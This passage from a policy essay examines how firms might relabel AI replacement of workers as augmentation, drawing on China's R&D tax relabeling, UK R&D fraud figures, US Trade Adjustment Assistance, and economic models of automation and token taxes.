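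The 24.2% is relabeling's share of all the R&D these companies reported. Its share of the increase must be larger, because the companies were already doing some research. In the model, real R&D rose by 16.4% at the median participating company. If a company reported 100 yuan of R&D, about 76 would be real, compared with 65 without the program. Its reported R&D would have risen by 35 yuan, and 24 of those, or nearly 70%, would be relabeling. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines an average with a median.

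Companies could also have qualified by misreporting their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. Reporting lower sales would have raised a company's R&D share, and reporting higher sales could have moved it into a larger size group with an easier threshold. They suggest that managers want to report sales accurately because their own performance ratings depend on sales, and that the tax authority holds invoices from the company's business partners. Travel expenses are harder to check because nobody outside the company has a similar record of what a business trip was for.

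An AI subscription presents much the same problem. The supplier's invoice would show what the support company paid for its drafting tool, but only the company would know whether its agents revise the drafts or just send them.

### Tighter checks in Britain

The UK also gives companies tax relief for R&D, and its tax authority, HMRC, publishes estimates of how much it loses to error and fraud, which covers everything from honest mistakes to deliberate cheating. A common error is claiming for spending that was not part of qualifying research. The figures below come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and, for the latest year, from the accounting firm BDO's article *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*.

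| Tax year | Share of relief lost to error and fraud | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2024–25 | 5.9% | £481 million |

Bloomberg Tax reports that HMRC had underestimated the risk, which came mostly from small and medium-sized businesses, and attributes the improvement to more compliance work and tighter rules. HMRC now opens enquiries into randomly chosen claims, so even a claim that looks ordinary may be checked. HMRC still processed 90% of claims within 40 days, according to BDO. Regfollower, a tax news site, says companies claimed £7.6 billion for 2023–24, only 2% less than the year before, although claims under the scheme for smaller companies fell. The government also changed the rates of relief in that period, so the checks may not explain all of the improvement.

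HMRC has revised its estimates before, and the 5.9% could change as it finishes more enquiries. *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, a summary by another accounting firm, Azets, describes error and fraud as still falling. But the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government's accounts, qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because error and fraud in R&D relief remained material.

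### Deciding why a job was lost

R&D relief starts from a company's own description of its spending, but government investigators chose the label under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962. The program paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers, their employer, their union or a state agency could file a petition on behalf of everyone in a layoff, and the Department of Labor had to approve or deny it.

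GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, explains the legal test as it then stood. Apart from some basic conditions, such as a significant share of the company's workers losing their jobs or being at risk, a petition based on imports had to show that:

1. the company's sales or production had fallen;
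2. imports that were similar to its products, or competed directly with them, had risen;
3. the rise in imports had "contributed importantly" to the fall in sales or production and to the layoffs.

Workers could also qualify if their company had moved production to certain countries, or if it supplied or finished goods for another company whose workers had qualified. Investigators surveyed the company, asked its customers whether they had switched to imports, and checked industry-wide figures. California's new layoff law, by contrast, relies on the employer's account of whether AI was a substantial cause.

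Small changes in the test, and in how strictly officials interpreted it, had large effects. The original law required imports resulting from trade agreements to be the major cause of the job loss. Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years or so. Congress loosened the standard in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982) found that the Labor Department denied about 60% of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85% in 1981. Leibenluft puts the 1980 approval rate much higher, at 81%, perhaps because that figure counts workers instead of petitions, but also shows approvals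 falling sharply a year later.

From 2004 to 2006 the department approved 66% of petitions and took 32 days on average to process them. Workers appealed 16% of its denials, and it reversed about a third of the denials they appealed, though workers presumably appealed when they had the strongest case. Some disputes lasted much longer. Brooks-Rubin, in *The Certification Process for Trade Adjustment Assistance*, quotes a federal judge who spent four years on a case about Chevron workers and called it "a monument to the flaws and dysfunctions" of the program's administration.

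### The same layoff, a different investigator

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, examined how much the decision on a petition depended on the investigator who handled it. The department assigned petitions mainly according to investigators' workloads, so similar petitions from the same industry could go to different investigators more or less by chance. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other cases that they approved, then compared workers within the same narrow industry, adjusting for investigators' experience and specialization.

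Workers whose investigator had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher were about 6 points more likely to be approved. Two investigators whose rates differed by that much must have disagreed on at least 6 of every 100 comparable petitions, and perhaps on many more, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in an approval rate. An official deciding whether AI had replaced someone would start with much less than these investigators, who had a legal standard, the power to subpoena company records, and decades of earlier cases to learn from.

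Being assigned a strict investigator cost workers a lot of money. Hyman used the same near-random assignment to estimate what approval was worth, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers whose petitions failed. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that decade.

Employers' cooperation also seems to have mattered. After adjusting for other differences, petitions that companies filed succeeded 22 percentage points more often than those from state career centers, likely in part because the companies had the evidence. GAO reports that when the department missed its 40-day deadline, it was often because company officials were slow to send information.

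TAA gave companies little reason to withhold evidence, because the aid cost them nothing. Hyman even worries that some companies, especially those with unions or in company towns, might have laid off extra workers once they knew the government would look after them, and so counts only workers who left before the decision. A tax on replacement would give companies a reason to withhold evidence, because they would still have most of it and sending it to the investigator could raise their tax bills.

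TAA also missed many of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft compares an estimate of up to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports in the early and mid-2000s with the average of about 130,000 workers a year that the program covered from 2004 to 2006. Some of the workers it missed may never have heard of it.

### From imports to automation

Several proposals would have extended TAA to workers who lost their jobs to machines. The *TAA for Automation Act of 2019*, a U.S. Senate bill from Gary Peters and three colleagues, defined automation as "using technology to produce a good or service previously produced by human work". That would cover the drafting tool, which writes replies that agents used to write. But workers would also have had to meet one of two conditions on the layoff.

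The simpler condition was that the workers' own company had shifted to "methods or systems primarily utilizing automation" and that this shift had contributed importantly to their job loss. If the support company cut its agents from 100 to 80, it could argue that its service still relied primarily on people because an agent sends every reply, and the 20 dismissed agents might get no aid.

The other condition covered workers whose company had lost sales or production because of automation in competing products or services. This could help agents at the competitor that needed 40 fewer people after losing 4,000 queries a week to the support company, even though the competitor had never bought an AI tool. As with imports, an investigator could ask the competitor's former customers where they had taken their business, but the customers might not know that their new supplier used AI.

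The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed that the department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and combine it with evidence about the particular job loss. The list would speed up some decisions but, like the occupation scores, could not settle a particular case without evidence about the layoff.

GAO had studied a similar shortcut for trade, under which the department would consider covering a whole industry once it had approved three petitions there within 180 days. In the 69 industries with complete data, the number of eligible workers could more than double without further conditions, but many of them would have lost their jobs for reasons other than trade. Stricter conditions, such as a rising share of imports over three years, would limit the increase to less than 10%.

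The 2019 bill died in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan. Congress then let TAA lapse, and since July 1, 2022, the department has not been able to investigate new petitions. According to the United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Fact Sheet 3* (2022), workers whose petitions had succeeded but who were still employed on that date also lost their benefits. They included about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee. The IAM Union, which represents machinists, has backed a bill to revive the program. Leibenluft doubts that help for people displaced by AI should depend mainly on why they lost their jobs, because efforts to exclude the "wrong" workers kept TAA from many of the people it was meant to help.

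### When relabeling pays

The same arithmetic applies to a Chinese manufacturer recording business travel as research and to an employer renaming its use of AI. Let *T* be the tax the firm saves with the better label, *C* the cost of getting it, *p* the chance that the authorities catch the firm, and *F* the penalty. A firm that gets caught has to pay *T* after all, and *F* on top. A firm that cares only about money therefore relabels when

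*T* > *C* + *p*(*T* + *F*).

Suppose a government charges a 10% tax on AI deployments that replace workers, and a company has a $1 million deployment. It owes $100,000. For $30,000 a year it can add a nominal reviewer, who approves whatever the software produces, and call the deployment augmentation. The chance of an audit is 5%, and losing one costs the company $100,000 in back tax and an equal penalty, so the expected cost is $10,000. Relabeling therefore costs $40,000 and saves $100,000, which leaves the company $60,000 better off.

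The government could change any of the four numbers behind that result. The table shows how far it would have to move each one, with the others held fixed, before relabeling stopped being profitable.

| What the government changes | Now | Needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | 5% | 35% | Auditing more than a third of deployments |
| Penalty | $100,000 | $1.3 million | Ruinous for a firm that made an honest mistake |
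| Cost of the reviewer | $30,000 | $90,000 | Writing a rule that only real review can satisfy |
| Tax rate | 10% | About 3.3% | A weaker reason to keep workers |

Chen and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the last row. With a 6% threshold, a larger reward (a special tax rate of 10% instead of 21%) raised the relabeled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points.

The 35% figure is optimistic because it assumes that every audit succeeds. If an audit had only a 50% chance of proving that the reviewer was nominal, the government would have to audit 70% of deployments. If the chance were one in three, even auditing every company would not be enough, because the expected loss of about $67,000 would still be less than the $70,000 the company gains before any audit. This is a realistic worry because companies in the Chinese program relabeled a lot of spending even though they had to pass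 a special audit to be certified.

Large firms would also benefit more than small ones if the reviewer cost the same for a deployment of any size. With the other numbers unchanged, hiring one to relabel would save money only on deployments above about $333,000, so a small firm would pay the tax instead.

The condition ignores that some firms obey the law even when cheating would pay and others break it by accident, so a higher penalty would not prevent all the errors HMRC counts. It also treats the label as all or nothing, while firms can exaggerate by degrees. Chen and colleagues found that overstating R&D slightly costs a firm little, but the cost rises steeply with the share it invents. The companies best able to pass off replacement as augmentation may therefore be those that already do some real augmentation. If employees rewrite half the software's drafts, their employer has to exaggerate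 only about the other half.

### A leaky label can still be worth having

A legal line between augmentation and replacement could be worth drawing even if some companies mislabel what they do. China's tax break for research raised real research as well as reported research, and Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a company's real R&D raises its productivity by 9%. If no other company benefited from that research, the program would have lowered national welfare by 0.14%, almost entirely because of what companies spent on certification and relabeling. But companies also learn from each other's research, and the program breaks even if doubling R&D across all research-performing companies raises each one's productivity by 6.9% through this learning. Chen and colleagues cite estimates of about 20%, at which the program would raise welfare by 0.27%.

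This defense works for research because economists have estimated what research is worth to other firms. There is no comparable estimate of the harm from replacing workers, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in their case for pro-worker AI. Without one, a government could not tell whether a policy that lost a quarter of its effect to relabeling would still be worthwhile.

A program's design also affects how much leakage is tolerable. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit, which pays for each extra yuan of R&D. If nobody relabels, the credit costs the treasury 0.15 for each unit of extra real research, compared with 2.5 for InnoCom. If companies relabel 24% of what they report, the credit's cost rises to 4.13 and InnoCom becomes cheaper. The credit is cheaper when relabeling is below about 14%. InnoCom has an advantage because companies must apply and show a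 lot of research, which lets officials concentrate on a small group.

A subsidy for augmentation could work the same way, with firms applying and officials checking each application closely. This approach could not work for a tax on replacement, because firms that expected to owe it would have no reason to report themselves.

Tax law relies on other imprecise distinctions. American businesses pay payroll tax on their employees' wages but not on what they pay independent contractors. Whether a worker counts as an employee depends largely on how much control the business has over the work. Some firms call employees contractors to save money, and the authorities and courts argue over individual cases, but the government has kept the distinction for decades.

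Workers can provide evidence about which side of the line between employees and contractors they fall on. Someone wrongly treated as a contractor has to pay more tax and may lose unemployment insurance, so they have a good reason to complain, and they can describe the job in detail. Trade investigators could similarly ask a company's customers what they had bought instead. Evidence would be harder to get for a line between augmentation and replacement. With the support company's drafting tool, the best witness would be the reviewer who approves every draft without reading it, and that person's job might depend on the company keeping its label.

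## Taxing replacement directly: automation taxes and what they would be charged on

The 10% tax that a nominal reviewer helped a company avoid was hypothetical, but several economists have worked out whether governments should tax automation, and how heavily. Their answers range from no tax to one as large as the cost of the AI itself, mostly because they want the tax to solve different problems. The problem also determines what a tax collector would have to measure.

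### How US taxes treat workers and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the means-tested benefits that people lose when they earn more. The effective rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct equipment costs from taxable profit sooner. If a firm can deduct the whole cost in the first year, the government in effect pays the same share of the purchase as it later takes of the profit, so the corporate tax no longer discourages the investment. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the full first-year deduction became permanent in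 2025.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a version of the standard task model to work out how the gap affects jobs. In the model, firms first automate the tasks where machines have the biggest advantage over people, and stop where a machine costs the same as a person. The last task they automate therefore saves them almost nothing but still takes work away from someone. The economists call this "so-so" automation.

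If taxes make people more expensive than machines, firms automate too many tasks. Giving workers back the tasks that machines did only slightly more cheaply would hardly reduce output, and the gain in employment would outweigh that loss. The model assumes that workers who lose a job suffer a lasting 15% cut in earnings, which their employers do not take into account.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the best remedy is to set taxes on labor and capital at the right levels, which would make an automation tax unnecessary. They see a role for an automation tax when a government can't do this, for example because the owners of capital are politically powerful or might move their money abroad.

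### Taxing only the weak automation

Given the tax rates of the 2010s, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15%. With this tax, a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. For a task that people do for $100, the firm would keep the people if a machine could do it for $95, but would automate if the machine could do it for $70.

Acemoglu and colleagues predict that this 10.15% automation tax would raise employment by 1.14% and labor's share of national income by 1.93 percentage points. Output would fall by 0.10%, and overall welfare would rise by the equivalent of a 0.09% increase in consumption. These estimates assume a 10% effective tax on capital. The MIT Stone Center presents the 10.15% figure alongside today's 5% rate on machines, but that lower rate would probably justify a higher automation tax.

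Acemoglu and colleagues would charge the tax only on equipment that does tasks beyond the cutoff, where people still have an advantage. They would not tax machines in the tasks that machines do much better, and might even subsidize them, because cheaper machines there create work for people in the other tasks.

A tax collector would therefore need to know which tasks each firm has automated and what each would have cost if people had done it. Most taxpayers understate their gains, but a firm would want to overstate this labor cost to exaggerate its savings, because automation that saves 30% is exempt and automation that saves 5% is not.

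Whether the company owes the tax would also depend on how the collector divides up the job. Suppose that answering a batch of queries used to cost the support company $100 in agents' time, including $40 for drafting. The tool halves the drafting time, so the agents now cost $80, and the software costs $12. The whole job is 8% cheaper, which is below the cutoff, so the company would owe the tax. But if the collector treated drafting as the task, the company would owe nothing, because the cost of drafting fell by 20%, from $40 to $32.

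If the government taxed every automated task at the same rate and let firms decide which ones were still worth automating, it would not have to measure savings. It would still have to find out which tasks firms had automated, and the tax would discourage the productive automation that Acemoglu and colleagues want to protect.

In a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the labor economist Lawrence Katz noted that American tax law can distinguish buildings from equipment and software, and long-lived assets from short-lived ones. But it has no separate categories for software that helps workers and software that displaces them. Katz expected "a whole new range of tax shenanigans" as firms relabeled their assets. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, thought it was still an open question how much weight tax policy should give automation relative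 to other considerations.

### Taxing robots because of inequality

Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, consider a government that can't fully compensate the losers from new technology through the income tax, and so may want to slow the technology down. They derive formulas for the best tax that rely on few assumptions about how the economy works and mainly require evidence of how the technology changes the distribution of wages.

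MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that applying that approach to robots gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, and that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. This is because a tax only influences decisions about the next robot, which may affect wages less than earlier ones did.

This kind of tax would be much easier to administer. It would apply the same rate to every robot, whether or not the robot had replaced anyone, so a firm would gain nothing by claiming that its robot helped workers. The collector would still have to define a robot, which is easier for a welding arm than for software. Economists would have to supply the evidence on wages, which is thin for generative AI. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, young workers' employment changed much more than their pay, so a formula based only on wage rates could miss most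 of the effect.

Other economists who study redistribution disagree about whether robots should be taxed at all. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) finds that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labor force, but that the best tax falls to zero as they retire, because younger people can choose their occupations knowing what robots can do. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero even after automation becomes more productive, because the tax would discourage long-run investment that is worth more than the redistribution.

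### Why competing firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue for a tax even if the government cares only about profits. They reason that workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings while its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

The numbers below come from one of their illustrations, with the wage scaled to $100. There are seven identical firms.

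1. A person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating.
2. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales.
3. The seven firms share that loss equally. The firm that automated loses $5 and its competitors lose $30 between them.
4. Each further task is harder to automate. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

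A firm gains $65 from automating a task, so it keeps automating until the next task would cost $65 to integrate, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms acted together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. In the model, each firm's profit averages $6.13 more per task at 35% than with no AI, but only $1.63 more at 65%. Workers also earn less at 65% than at 35%.

The firms can see all this and still choose 65%, because it is the most profitable choice for each of them whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopoly would bear the whole loss and stop at 35%.

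Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its competitors, which is $30 in this example. The tax reduces the firm's gain from $65 to $35, and the firm stops automating at 35%. In the model, a tax on profits would not change the most profitable level of automation, because it takes the same fraction of profit at every level. A universal basic income would give everyone more to spend but would not change the firm's decision either.

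The government could set the rate using industry-wide figures, but to collect the tax it would need to know how much each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a tax authority could require firms to report this and check their payroll and purchasing records. They add that the tax doesn't have to be precise, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between 65% and 35%. A $15 tax would halve the gap and so remove three-quarters of the loss.

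Evasion is a bigger concern than errors in the rate. By the same formula, if the government charges the correct $30 but half of the firms avoid it by relabeling, the tax removes only half of the loss. A lower tax that every firm paid would do more good.

### What the layoff model assumes

The most important assumption for a regulator is that each automated task removes one worker. The model has no augmentation, so taxing automated tasks is the same as taxing lost jobs. The two taxes would differ for the support company, whose software writes all the drafts whether the company ends up with 80 agents or 112. The model also assumes that total spending on the industry's products depends on people's incomes and not on prices, so cheaper service never brings in more money. That rules out the case in which the company adds staff.

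The result also depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would increase its competitors' sales, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses. Whether workers displaced by AI will suffer similar losses is an empirical question.

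The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, the same formula would give 61% automation instead of 65%, a fairly small change. Falling wages do not remove the problem either, and more productive AI makes it worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others.

The model's single industry is a more serious limitation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think adding industries would make the losses larger, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. But the model doesn't count the money that owners spend or invest elsewhere, which also becomes someone's sales. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls.

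Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that they have identified a possible danger but have not shown that it is happening. One sign of it would be an industry's profits falling while it laid off large numbers of people, because cheaper production should normally raise profits. They wrote in March 2026 that displacement was not yet large enough for this pattern to appear.

| Who | Problem the tax addresses | What the tax falls on | Size |
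|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Taxes favor machines over workers | Equipment in tasks that machines do only slightly more cheaply | 10.15% |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots change the wage distribution | Robots | 1% to 3.7% of their value |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Today's routine workers lose out | Robots | Above zero now, falling to zero |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Inequality | Robots | Zero |
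| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs cut other firms' sales | Each automated task | $30 in the example, as much as the AI costs |

### What actual proposals would charge

Governments and campaigners have mostly proposed simpler taxes than these. Each one avoids some of the measurement and gives firms a different way out.

South Korea came closest to a robot tax in 2017, when it reduced a tax credit for companies that invested in automation. This made robots a little more expensive without taxing them directly. If a credit falls by 2 percentage points, for example, a $1 million machine costs $20,000 more after tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research suggesting that the Korean policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

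The tax base here is spending on equipment, which appears on an invoice. Officials don't need to know whether a machine replaced anyone, so the rule treats machines that help workers the same as machines that replace them. A firm could avoid the change by renting the technology or by claiming the purchase under another credit, if there is one. The rule would barely affect the support company, which pays a monthly bill for its drafting tool and owns no robots.

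As mayor of New York City, Bill de Blasio proposed charging employers payroll taxes for each job they eliminated through automation. Suppose the charge was five years of payroll tax. US payroll tax is 15.3% of most wages, counting both the employer's and the worker's share. Replacing an agent who earns $45,000 would cost the company about $34,400, and replacing 20 would cost about $690,000. The company would save $900,000 a year in wages, so it would recover the charge in about nine months, not counting the cost of the software.

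A charge like this might therefore delay some layoffs more than it prevented them. It would also depend on the cause of each job loss, and employers in New York State rarely name automation when asked. With $690,000 at stake, the support company would blame weak demand or wait for 20 agents to quit. Firms that never hired the workers would owe nothing.

The law professor Ryan Abbott and the tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider wanted a tax that firms couldn't avoid by disputing the cause of job losses. *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) argues that tax policy encourages automation even when people would do the work more efficiently. One remedy it proposes is a "corporate self-employment tax" to replace the wage taxes a firm would have paid if people had done the work. The tax could depend on the ratio of a company's profits to its employees' pay (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

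Suppose the support company makes a profit of $1 million and pays its 100 agents $4.5 million, a profit-to-payroll ratio of 0.22. It cuts 20 agents, which saves $900,000, and spends $200,000 on software. Its profit rises to $1.7 million and its payroll falls to $3.6 million, so the ratio more than doubles to 0.47. Calculating the ratio doesn't require deciding whether the software augmented or replaced the agents.

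The ratio can rise for other reasons. If the company instead grew to 112 agents and its profit rose to $1.4 million, the ratio would be 0.28, and the company would owe more tax after hiring 12 people. A company that owns valuable patents and employs few people would have a high ratio without replacing anyone. A company that replaced its whole staff and lost money would owe nothing. Firms could also lower the ratio by moving profits to a foreign subsidiary or paying their executives more. If the support company sent the agents' work to a contractor, its payroll would fall and it would look as if it had automated the work.

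Senator Bernie Sanders's more direct idea is for the public to own half of the biggest AI companies, according to the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*. This also needs no definition of replacement, because the base is the companies' shares. The public would get part of the profits from AI, but employers would have the same reasons as before to buy AI. They could also switch to AI from a foreign company or one too small for the plan to cover. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, even giving workers half the profits of the firms that automate would only reduce automation from 65% of tasks to about 64%.

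In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026), who campaigns for a basic income, proposes taxing automation unless the firm shares the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. With the tool, the support company's agents handle 125 queries in a five-day week, so in a four-day week they could handle 100, as many as they handled in five days without it.

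The government would want firms to avoid the tax this way, and it could check payroll records to see whether they had. Lower prices would be much harder to verify. A company could raise its prices before the tax began and then cut them, or claim that they would have been higher without AI. The government would still have to decide which firms had automated and so owed either the tax or a share of the gains.

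### Lost output and firms that leave

Bogenschneider divides the usual case against a robot tax into two claims: that robots are more efficient than people, so taxing them wastes resources, and that robots are capital, which always moves away from taxes. Opponents state the first claim strongly. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the robot tax a prime example of how a harmful idea becomes fashionable.

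Acemoglu and colleagues can answer the efficiency objection, since their tax would reduce output by only 0.10%. But the loss is that small only because the tax stops automation that was barely worth doing. Katz's practical objection strengthens the opponents' economic one, because if tax officials couldn't tell weak automation from strong and taxed all software alike, they would also discourage the kind that makes products much cheaper.

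The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that supporters of AI taxes assume any gain for capital must be a loss for labor. That may be true of some politicians, but not of the economists. Acemoglu and colleagues think machines often help workers, and one version of their policy lowers the general tax on capital while taxing weak automation. In the layoff model, too much automation also hurts owners.

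Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves raise the risk of firms moving abroad, which is harder to answer. If California taxed the drafting tool, the support company could hire a contractor in Manila that used the same tool. The state would then lose the 80 remaining jobs as well as the 20 the software replaced. How likely this is depends on the size of the tax and how easily the work can move. Call center work can be sent overseas, unlike hospital nursing.

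Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border, like those some governments have planned for carbon. A border charge would be hard to apply to services. Officials can estimate the emissions from a ton of imported steel if they know what kind of furnace made it, but a company that buys customer support from abroad receives only the replies and may not know how much of the work AI did.

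### Revenue or steering

Supporters often want an automation tax to raise money as well as protect jobs. In *A Taxing Dilemma*, for example, one purpose of a robot tax is to make up for the tax revenue that governments lose when machines replace workers. The two aims conflict, because a tax that persuades firms not to automate collects little from them.

In its ideal form, the tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would collect nothing directly, because firms would leave every taxed task to people. They estimate that government revenue would still rise by 1.41%, since more people would be working and paying tax. In the layoff example, a finance ministry that expected firms to keep automating 65% of tasks would budget for $19.50 per task in the industry, but would receive $10.50 once firms cut back to 35%. If it spent the money on retraining, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend, and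 the retraining worked, the right tax would be lower.

It isn't clear that governments need the revenue from an automation tax yet. Bastani and Waldenström found that labor's share of national income was broadly stable in most rich countries from 1995 to 2021, although it fell in the United States. Their figures end before generative AI spread, so they don't show what will happen next. They also think regulation may deal with some of AI's problems better than taxes.

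If labor income does shrink, a government that wants revenue needs a large tax base that firms can't easily move or disguise. It has no particular reason to tax replacement, and a tax that depends on why a company bought its software is poorly suited to raising revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxation in an AI economy only as a way to raise revenue and deliberately leave out its use in steering technology.

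The two sides of the robot tax debate disagree less about shifting some of the tax burden from labor to capital, which a government could do without asking any firm what its AI had replaced. Abbott argued for a robot tax at an MIT event against Ryan Avent, a columnist at The Economist, and the audience sided with Avent. But according to Somers, who reported on the debate for MIT Sloan, both men wanted to shift some of the burden to capital.

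## Policies that do not need the distinction

Shifting taxes from labor to capital is one way to avoid classifying AI deployments. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, including levies on data centers, chips, data and AI companies. Most would tax something that meters or invoices already record, such as electricity or revenue.

The policies that relate most directly to jobs are new tax rates on labor and capital, taxes on tokens, charges on layoffs, and credits for firms that keep or train workers. With each, a government gives up some control over whom it charges or helps, and it usually has to make some other distinction instead.

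### Lower taxes on labor, higher taxes on capital

Acemoglu and colleagues proposed the automation tax only as a second choice. They would rather tax labor at 18.22% instead of 25.5%, and capital at 26.65% instead of the 10% that applied to equipment and software in the 2010s. They estimate that this would raise employment by 4.02%, compared with 1.14% for the automation tax, and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. The welfare gain would be about four times as large as under the automation tax.

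Acemoglu and colleagues find that the optimal tax rate is lower for labor than for capital because of frictions in the labor market. Economists usually advise taxing most lightly whatever shrinks most when taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues think labor and capital respond about equally, which alone would imply similar rates. But in their model, people work until the cost to them of another hour equals (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *τ*) times what the hour produces, where *τ* is the tax on labor and *ρ* is the loss from frictions, which acts like a second tax. With *ρ* at 15%, (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *τ*) is 0.63 when the tax is 25.5% and 0.70 when it is 18.22%.

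Under this policy, firms separate weak automation from strong automation themselves. If the whole cut in labor tax reached the support company as lower labor costs, an agent who cost $45,000 would cost about $3,300 less. The company would keep a person wherever software saved it less than that, and would still automate where software saved $20,000. It knows its own savings, so no official has to measure them. In practice, workers would probably get part of the tax cut as higher pay, which would weaken the effect on the company's decision.

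Cutting labor taxes also looks like a cheaper way to create jobs than cutting capital taxes. The MIT Stone Center reports the economists' estimate that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government more than $162,000 per job created. Giving up the same revenue through labor tax cuts would have cost less than $46,000 per job.

These results come from a model, and some evidence on actual tax changes is more favorable to tax breaks for capital. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of the rules that let firms deduct equipment costs sooner. Employment grew about 2% more in counties with high exposure to those rules than in counties with low exposure, though wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have shifted from other counties.

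A higher tax on capital also makes machines more expensive in tasks where they are far better than people. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this drawback if the government can cut labor taxes as far as they recommend. If it can't, their best policy is to lower the capital tax to 8.39% and add a 12.9% automation tax, which would raise employment by 1.59%. The government would then need to identify automation in order to tax it.

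Another limit is that the support company does not own the AI it uses. It pays a monthly bill, which it can deduct in full from its taxable profit, like wages. A higher capital tax would fall on the AI provider and affect the company only if the provider raised its prices. A cut in payroll taxes would affect the company directly.

Some lawmakers want to raise taxes specifically on AI's capital. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden would stop data centers from deducting equipment costs in the first year. Officials would then have to decide what counts as a data center, and the Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that investment could move abroad. It wants a neutral tax code that treats all investments alike and taxes the profits. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy also wants neutrality, but between machines and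 workers, so it would tighten the deductions.

A rebalanced tax system would mainly have to distinguish between income from work and income from capital. People already exploit this distinction. Someone who runs their own company, for example, can often choose whether to take money out as salary or as profit, and a bigger gap between the two tax rates would make that choice matter more. But tax authorities have policed the distinction for decades, and it doesn't depend on what the company's software does.

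A higher tax on capital income would also raise more money if replacement spread. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel discuss a study of how AI could affect the US budget over thirty years. AI reduced the projected federal debt in every scenario, most of all when workers lost their jobs and the gains went to a wealthy few. Those gains are lightly taxed today, and taxing them at ordinary income rates would bring the debt below its current level of about 101% of national income, whereas official projections have it rising to 175% by 2056. The treasury would collect that money without having to determine which firms had replaced workers.

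### Taxing tokens

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. Supporters often present it as a counterpart to payroll tax. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out that American firms pay social security contributions for each worker but not for AI. He would start the tax at a low rate and raise it gradually. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar case for taxing both tokens and robots (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens*).

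Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues turned the idea into a bill, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to two House committees. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the text, says that companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models would owe the larger of two amounts:

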